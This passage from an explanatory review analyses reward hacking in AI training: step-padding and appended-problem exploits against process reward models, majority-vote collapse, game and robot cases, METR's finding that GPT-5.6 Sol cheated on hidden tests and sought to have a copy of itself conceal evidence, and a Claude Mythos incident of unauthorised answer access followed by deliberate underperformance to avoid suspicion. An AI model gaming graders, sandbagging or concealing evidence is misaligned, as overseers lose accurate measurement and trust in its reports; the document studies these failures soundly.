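(For process rewards alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Cheng and colleagues give an average of 49.3%, but their five individual scores average 48.3%.)

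The combination did best with all three models. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of its five-point lead over outcome rewards comes from one benchmark, where accuracy was 82.5% with the combination and 60.0% with outcome rewards. Scores on that benchmark move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 questions, so the difference is nine answers. Without that benchmark, the lead shrinks to 0.6 points for this model but stays at about 3.4 points for the other two.

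The table does not show what happened later in the runs trained on process rewards alone. At step 270 of one run, the outcome reward, which the researchers recorded but did not train on, fell sharply while the process reward rose. This is over-optimisation (cause 4), and it occurred in every experiment that used only process rewards. The best saved copy of the model came from before the fall, but the process reward could not have been used to identify it.

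By the end of training, the model was answering maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model scoring each step from the text so far, with no information about whether anything follows. A polite phrase can score well because it contains no mathematical error.

The minimum rule does not prevent this either, because removing steps can never lower a minimum. The three planning steps in the example have a minimum of 0.75, while the full attempt has a minimum of −0.70. Even a flawless solution that began with the same plan could score no higher than 0.75. The minimum rule avoids the reward that summing can give to unnecessary steps, but it gives no reward for finishing. Outcome rewards on 800 of the 8,000 problems supplied that incentive, and training with them remained stable.

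### Many tiny steps, or a single huge one

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained reward models that judge each step in words and then give a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. To label the training data without an answer key, they had a larger model check each solution 16 times and took the majority vote on each step. They then compared several ways of turning the reward models' judgements into a reward for a 7-billion-parameter model.

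One rule combined the verdict y, which is 1 or 0, with the share of steps judged correct:

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Here n is the number of steps and k is the number that are correct. The model learned to split simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, when it spelled out basic additions. The training reward rose steadily, but this rule gave the lowest test accuracy of the four rules compared.

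A new calculation shows why training rewards such padding. A failed solution with 3 wrong steps out of 19 receives a reward of 0.34, and adding 20 trivial correct steps raises this to 0.37. The training method samples 16 solutions per problem and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. If all 16 get the same verdict, their rewards differ only because of the share of correct steps, and rescaling turns small differences like this one into large ones.

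Another rule had the opposite effect, and the model began to put its entire solution into one step. The rule gave each step of a K-step solution a reward of 1/K if correct and −1/K if incorrect, so a fully correct solution earned a total of 1 whatever its length. The incentive to use one step arose in the next stage, when training subtracted the average reward per step.

Suppose the model samples two correct solutions, one with a single step and one with ten. The single step earns a reward of 1 and each of the ten steps earns 0.1, so the average over all eleven steps is about 0.18. Subtracting this average from each step's reward gives the one-step solution a credit of about 0.82 and the first step of the ten-step solution a credit of 10 × (0.1 − 0.18), or about −0.82. The two equally good solutions get opposite credit because the model divided them into different numbers of steps.

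Cheng and colleagues found the same exploit when they subtracted the average reward per step. Their program started a new step at each blank line, so the model stopped leaving blank lines and wrote very long single-step solutions. They fixed this with a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

Rahman and colleagues got their best results from step judgements with a more selective rule. It applies the verdict on the whole solution only to steps whose judgement agrees with that verdict, so it does not penalise steps judged correct in failed solutions or reward steps judged incorrect in successful ones. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer under this rule too, and the reward model missed most of the errors in them.

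### A perfect score for the wrong problem

Using only the final verdict removes the direct incentive to add or merge steps, but the verdict is still a proxy. Rahman and colleagues did not restrict the format of solutions in their first runs with this reward. The training reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while benchmark accuracy fell to near zero.

The model had learned to attempt the problem and then append a different problem that it could solve. The reward model scored the appended solution and approved it. A simpler reward model that gave a verdict without scoring the steps worked until about training step 400, then failed suddenly. This exploit therefore does not depend on adding up step scores, and minimum credit would not have prevented it.

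The remedy was a format check that gave a solution no reward unless it contained exactly one marked answer, with no text after it. With this check, training with the reward model that explained its judgements produced an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on the answer key. Some of these benchmarks are small, but the gap was similar, 45.2% to 41.4%, when accuracy was averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

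A proxy can beat the true reward because a reward model that checks the working can sometimes distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, which an answer key can't do. The 14-billion-parameter reward model also learned from the judgements of a 32-billion-parameter model, so it may have passed on information that isn't in the answer key. A version that judged steps without writing explanations reached only 44.1%, about the same as the answer key.

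### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Another proxy needs neither a reward model nor an answer key. The model answers each problem several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the answer that was most likely before training towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

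The argument is that voting creates a feedback loop. The most likely answer tends to win the vote and receive the reward, which makes it more likely to win the next vote. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.5 and the right one with probability 0.3, and takes enough samples for the wrong one to win every time. If each update multiplies the winner's probability by e and rescales, three updates raise the wrong answer's probability to 0.95 and cut the right one's to 0.03. A KL penalty stops the probability from converging to 1, but a weak penalty makes little difference.

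Zhang and colleagues use this result to explain why accuracy collapses in training on majority votes, but the proof itself implies only a plateau. If the model locks in its most likely answer to each problem separately, it ends up right on every problem where the majority was right at the start. Its accuracy then equals its original majority-vote accuracy, which is often higher than its accuracy on a single attempt (57.4% versus 42.4% in the example at the start of this section). Accuracy would level off there because the votes contain no further information about the truth (cause 3).

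A collapse requires the model to learn something that carries over between problems. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "0" to everything, so its answers always match. Rahman and colleagues observed a similar collapse. Their majority-vote reward, based on 16 solutions per problem, at first worked about as well as the answer key. After 150 steps, accuracy collapsed because the model had learned to give identical wrong answers.

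Stopping training early can avoid this. In comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on majority votes solved 67.8% of 500 maths problems, and one trained with an answer key solved 67.4%. Their own method favours solutions whose intermediate steps already point towards the final answer. A model trained this way solved 68.2%, only two problems more than with majority voting, though the reward tracked correctness more steadily during training. The method still doesn't use the correct answers, so a model that reasons consistently towards a wrong answer could earn a high reward.

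### When only the final answer counts

Dropping the proxies and rewarding only correct answers can also lead to a plateau. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which a 4-billion-parameter language model answered questions by searching a collection of texts and was rewarded only for a correct final answer. Its performance climbed at first, then stalled around step 2,000, below that of Search-R1, a published agent with 3 billion parameters.

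Verma offers two explanations. First, the reward gave no guidance on when to search again or how to improve a poor query, so the agent mostly got better at its existing habits, including answering from memory. Second, the training method compares several answers to the same question. When all of them are right or all are wrong, their rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from comparing them. Both explanations fit cause 2, stalled learning.

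Part of the plateau had causes other than the reward. The limit on the agent's turns was too low for questions that needed several searches, and raising it to four improved accuracy on these by about 15 percentage points. Rewriting the description of the search tool also helped. The run therefore shows that a plateau can occur without a proxy, but not how much of this one a better reward would have removed.

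Verma next gave answers partial credit for word overlap with the correct answer, measured by a score called F1. This raised the plateau somewhat, but the agent still often answered from memory. Verma then added four more terms to the reward: a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated queries and invalid commands.

| Training step | Training reward | Exact answers on held-out questions |
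|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% |

The agent had learned to earn the behavioural reward terms without answering correctly. At step 1,000 it made about one search per question and scored about 88% on support from the text. Training broke down entirely at step 1,302, when answers grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run broke down again at step 1,416. These are single runs, and Verma warns that small evaluations had given misleading results for this agent, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

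Outcome rewards can also fail because the checker checks only the answer. In one run that combined both kinds of reward, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards. Until step 360, the checker rejected every highly repetitive solution. At step 361, some began to pass because they contained the right answer, and by step 365 rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply. Withholding the reward from solutions with repeated text didn't help much, because the model began repeating itself in different words.

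Cheng and colleagues conclude that the accepted repetitive solutions caused the collapse. The timing supports this, but the evidence comes from one run, and the repetition could equally have been an early symptom of a policy already breaking down. The training reward fell along with accuracy, so this was a failure of learning (cause 2), not a proxy rising while accuracy fell.

### Making the extra reward depend on a correct answer

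One way to keep the behavioural terms is to make them count only when the answer is right. Verma multiplied them by a *gate* that opens as the answer improves:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here B is the sum of the behavioural bonuses and penalties. The gate, F₁σ(F₁), is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F₁ score of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Suppose a wrong answer has B = 0.6 and a half-right answer has B = 0. Adding F₁ and B gives rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward. With the gate, the rewards are 0 and 0.5.

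The gate cancels penalties as well as bonuses, so an agent that gets the answer wrong loses nothing by making twenty pointless searches. Large penalties can also make a wrong answer earn more than a correct one. If B is −1.5, a perfect answer earns 1 − 0.73 × 1.5, or about −0.10, and a wrong one earns 0. To avoid this, the penalties for a correct answer minus its bonuses must stay below about 1.37. When every sampled answer to a hard question is completely wrong, all the rewards are 0 and the agent again has nothing to learn from.

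In LongTraceRL's comparison, described in the first section, giving the extra credit only for correct answers worked better. Verma's final agent beat Search-R1 on its strongest benchmarks and lost on others, but this evidence is harder to interpret because Verma had also changed the turn limit, the tool description and the training method.

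## Reports from games, robots and deployed AI systems

Researchers designed most of the experiments above to test whether a proxy would overtake the task. Developers have run into the same failure while working on something else. Their reports show what forms it takes outside planned tests, but usually omit the training curves and reward details needed to identify the cause.

### A boat that never finishes the race

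OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. OpenAI had assumed that high-scoring players would also finish the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

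The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players. According to OpenAI, its score was higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

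Under the solver test from the first section, the fault lies in the reward rather than the learning, because a policy that finishes the race scores lower than the agent. The agent's loop in the lagoon is a positive cycle, like the circles ridden by Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent. OpenAI published no training curve, so the case could belong to cause 1 or, if the agent finished races before it found the lagoon, to cause 4.

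*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. That explains the loop, but a shaping reward is added to another reward, and OpenAI mentions no reward for finishing. If the points were the whole reward, making them potential-based would remove the incentive to loop but give the agent no reason to finish, so the designer would also have to reward finishing.

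OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, collecting human feedback, or training on many similar games so that the agent could infer the goal of a race. It warned that, with the last approach, an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor in settings where it is dangerous.

### A robot arm that stops at the first brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Agents that received only a reward of 1 for each step with the bricks stacked learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce a stack. The researchers added a reward of 0.125 for having the fingers around the first brick and 0.25 for holding it at least 3 cm above the table. Agents given both partial rewards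 learned to grasp much faster than those rewarded only for grasping and stacking, but did not progress beyond grasping.

The agents may look as if they preferred the partial reward, but the amounts suggest otherwise. Suppose an agent is holding the brick with 100 steps left. If it goes on holding, it earns 25. If it gives up all reward for k steps while it places the brick, and then earns 1 per step for the stack, it gets 100 − k. Stacking is better unless the gap lasts 75 steps or more. (This calculation is new and ignores discounting.)

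Popov and colleagues' next experiment also points to stalled learning (cause 2). They kept the rewards the same but began some episodes with the brick already in the gripper. Some agents learned the whole task, even when the only partial reward was for grasping. When episodes began at random points along a trained controller's solution, every agent learned to stack within a million steps, using only the reward for stacking. Another solution was to keep the original starting positions and add rewards that rose smoothly as the hand approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second.

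Popov and colleagues also list failures from when they were still designing the rewards. One agent did not stack because it would have lost the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. Another flipped the brick over because the program measured the brick's position from the wrong point. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which points upwards after a flip. Popov and colleagues don't give the reward values they used at that stage, so readers can't check whether a finished stack would have scored higher.

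### What a catalogue can count

By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 cases of AI systems meeting their stated objective without doing what their designers intended. They merged existing lists and added cases that other researchers sent in. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which worked because of a bug in the simulator. In another, a robot hand hovered between the camera and an object, so the human evaluator thought it was grasping the object.

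One good example is enough to prove that a form of failure can happen, but a list of examples doesn't show how often it happens, because nobody submits the training runs that went as planned. The selection probably also favours some causes over others, since dull failures, such as a plateau in learning, are unlikely to be listed however common they are. From Popov and colleagues' paper, Krakovna and colleagues included the flipped brick but not the agents that learned to grasp and then stalled.

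Krakovna and colleagues expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve. This can't be tested with the catalogue, because a longer list may only mean that more people are training agents and looking for exploits. Pan and colleagues provide better evidence for it with experiments that varied the agents' capability directly.

### An evaluation that depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimated its *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

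METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same software setup.

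Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times: it solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts the cheating attempts as failures, 50% if the evaluator discards them, and 70% if the evaluator counts them as successes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, these three ways of counting gave very different time horizons.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
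|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

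The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, is the closest to a true reward, but it can underestimate ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. It also depends on evaluators detecting the cheating. METR notes that prompts and the wording of tasks can change how often models cheat, so the rate depends on the test setup as well as the model. The report covers only the finished model, so it doesn't show whether similar exploits had earned reward during OpenAI's training.

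METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed and approved the text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

It was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. A later model with less detected cheating would be harder to interpret, because it might cheat less or hide it better. The incidents that OpenAI reported included attempts by the earlier model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

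### Right answers by shortcuts

Hidden tests can be broken in a definite way, but a model can answer a science problem correctly without breaking anything and still skip the reasoning that the problem was meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this *solution hacking* in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. It includes guessing a formula from memory, trying candidates until one fits, and generalising from a few cases. The same technique can be legitimate in another problem, for instance if the model tries every possible case and that is an accepted method.

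Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from 11 models, and had a panel of language models judge whether each solution took a shortcut. Among solutions with the correct result, the share flagged ranged from 8.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, which they deliberately included as a weaker model. The panel flagged shortcuts more often on harder problems, in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions.

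Ren and colleagues call these figures lower bounds. On 300 solutions that experts had labelled, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. But sound solutions usually outnumber shortcuts, so there can be more false alarms than missed shortcuts. If 10% of solutions used shortcuts, a panel with those error rates would flag about 21%. It would undercount only if the true share were above about 30%. The labelled sample contained extra suspicious solutions, though, and the panel must raise fewer false alarms elsewhere, since it flagged only 2.2% of the textbook solutions. The figures are therefore rough estimates that could be too high or too low.

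They also depend on what counts as the true objective. One problem asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root, tested odd numbers near it for primality and multiplied sequences of primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched for the answer instead of deriving it as intended. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves that the answer is right. The solution therefore falls short only if the objective was to measure mathematical reasoning rather than to find the primes.

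In a further experiment, Ren and colleagues told three models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer. With the strictest instructions, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. They conclude that most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts. But the share of answers that were both correct and unflagged also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%, which accounts for 3.4 of the 8.2 points lost. The instructions therefore seem to have suppressed a fair amount of sound work.

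An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so training on one could reinforce these shortcuts. The study can't show that it did, because it examined the models' answers and not their training. In its comparison of successive versions, newer GPT and Gemini models took fewer shortcuts than older ones, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took more than Opus 4.7.

### Hacking learned in production training

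Developers can study the link to training directly, since they know their own rewards. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking that models learned in the company's production training environments. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite it as evidence that training on overt reward hacking makes models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. They suggest that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. (The *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's outputs.)

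One mitigation in the study was *inoculation prompting*, which means adding a statement to the training prompt that the exploit is allowed. Using the exploit then no longer conflicts with the instructions, so the model is less likely to learn to ignore what its developers want. Højmark and colleagues describe the method as partial and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour. The exploit also earns as much reward as before, so the model can still stop improving at the intended task.

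### Does reward become the goal?

An agent can "prefer" a proxy, in the sense defined in the first section, whether or not it pursues reward itself. The boat's circling doesn't show which kind of agent it is, but the two kinds would behave differently after someone corrected the reward. An agent that had only learned to hit targets would gradually lose the habit as hitting them stopped earning reward. One that tracked what its grader rewarded would behave well wherever it expected to be graded, but might not elsewhere.

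In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that agents will not generally come to value reward above all. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no habit of acting to get the button pressed, because training never reinforced one.

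Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, selection favours seeking reward, the goal and red objects equally. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness itself.

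In a 2023 note, Turner restricts the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly and do not plan with a model of the environment. He allows that agents may value reward to a lesser degree. He also had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. This gap matters a great deal now, because such a model has been trained on text about rewards and graders before it receives its first reward, so reasoning about the grader can occur early in training and be reinforced.

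The writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to a reply reported in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a forum in 2024. This disagreement is partly about words. A training algorithm can be built to increase reward while the policy it produces pursues something else. Gwern's view applies more clearly to a program that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, since it uses the reward every time it acts. For language models, the dispute is largely empirical.

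Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test for it. They wrote synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, that described what a grader rewards and what another authority wants, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and the company's leadership wants double ones, and in the other the preferences are swapped. If both copies use the style their grader rewards, their beliefs about the grader must be affecting their behaviour. The two authorities have to disagree because, in earlier tests with only one authority, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

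They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They then applied it to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training. Results for conflicts between other authorities changed much less, so the growth is unlikely to be only because later checkpoints learned more from the documents.

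Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so the documents mainly made the model keep its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, also had a small gap early in training and a large one later. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

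Reward hacking appears to strengthen the tendency. On short programming tasks, Højmark and colleagues measured how far a model's choice between two ways of writing a list moved towards the grader's preference. The average shift was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to reward-hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15.

This is stronger evidence on Turner's question than an ordinary exploit. A model that hard-codes the answers to a test may simply have learned a trick that was rewarded, whereas choosing a style of quotation mark because the grader is said to like it requires some use of beliefs about the grader. But the results do not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval as a means, for example to avoid being retrained, and Turner's claim concerns only the first. The checkpoints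 also had no safety training, so the results may not apply to the models people use.

Højmark and colleagues cite an incident from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos that is hard to classify. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that cared only about its score on that task would have submitted the perfect solution. The model's stated concern about getting caught fits seeking approval better than maximising a score, but it is unclear why the model would have sought approval.
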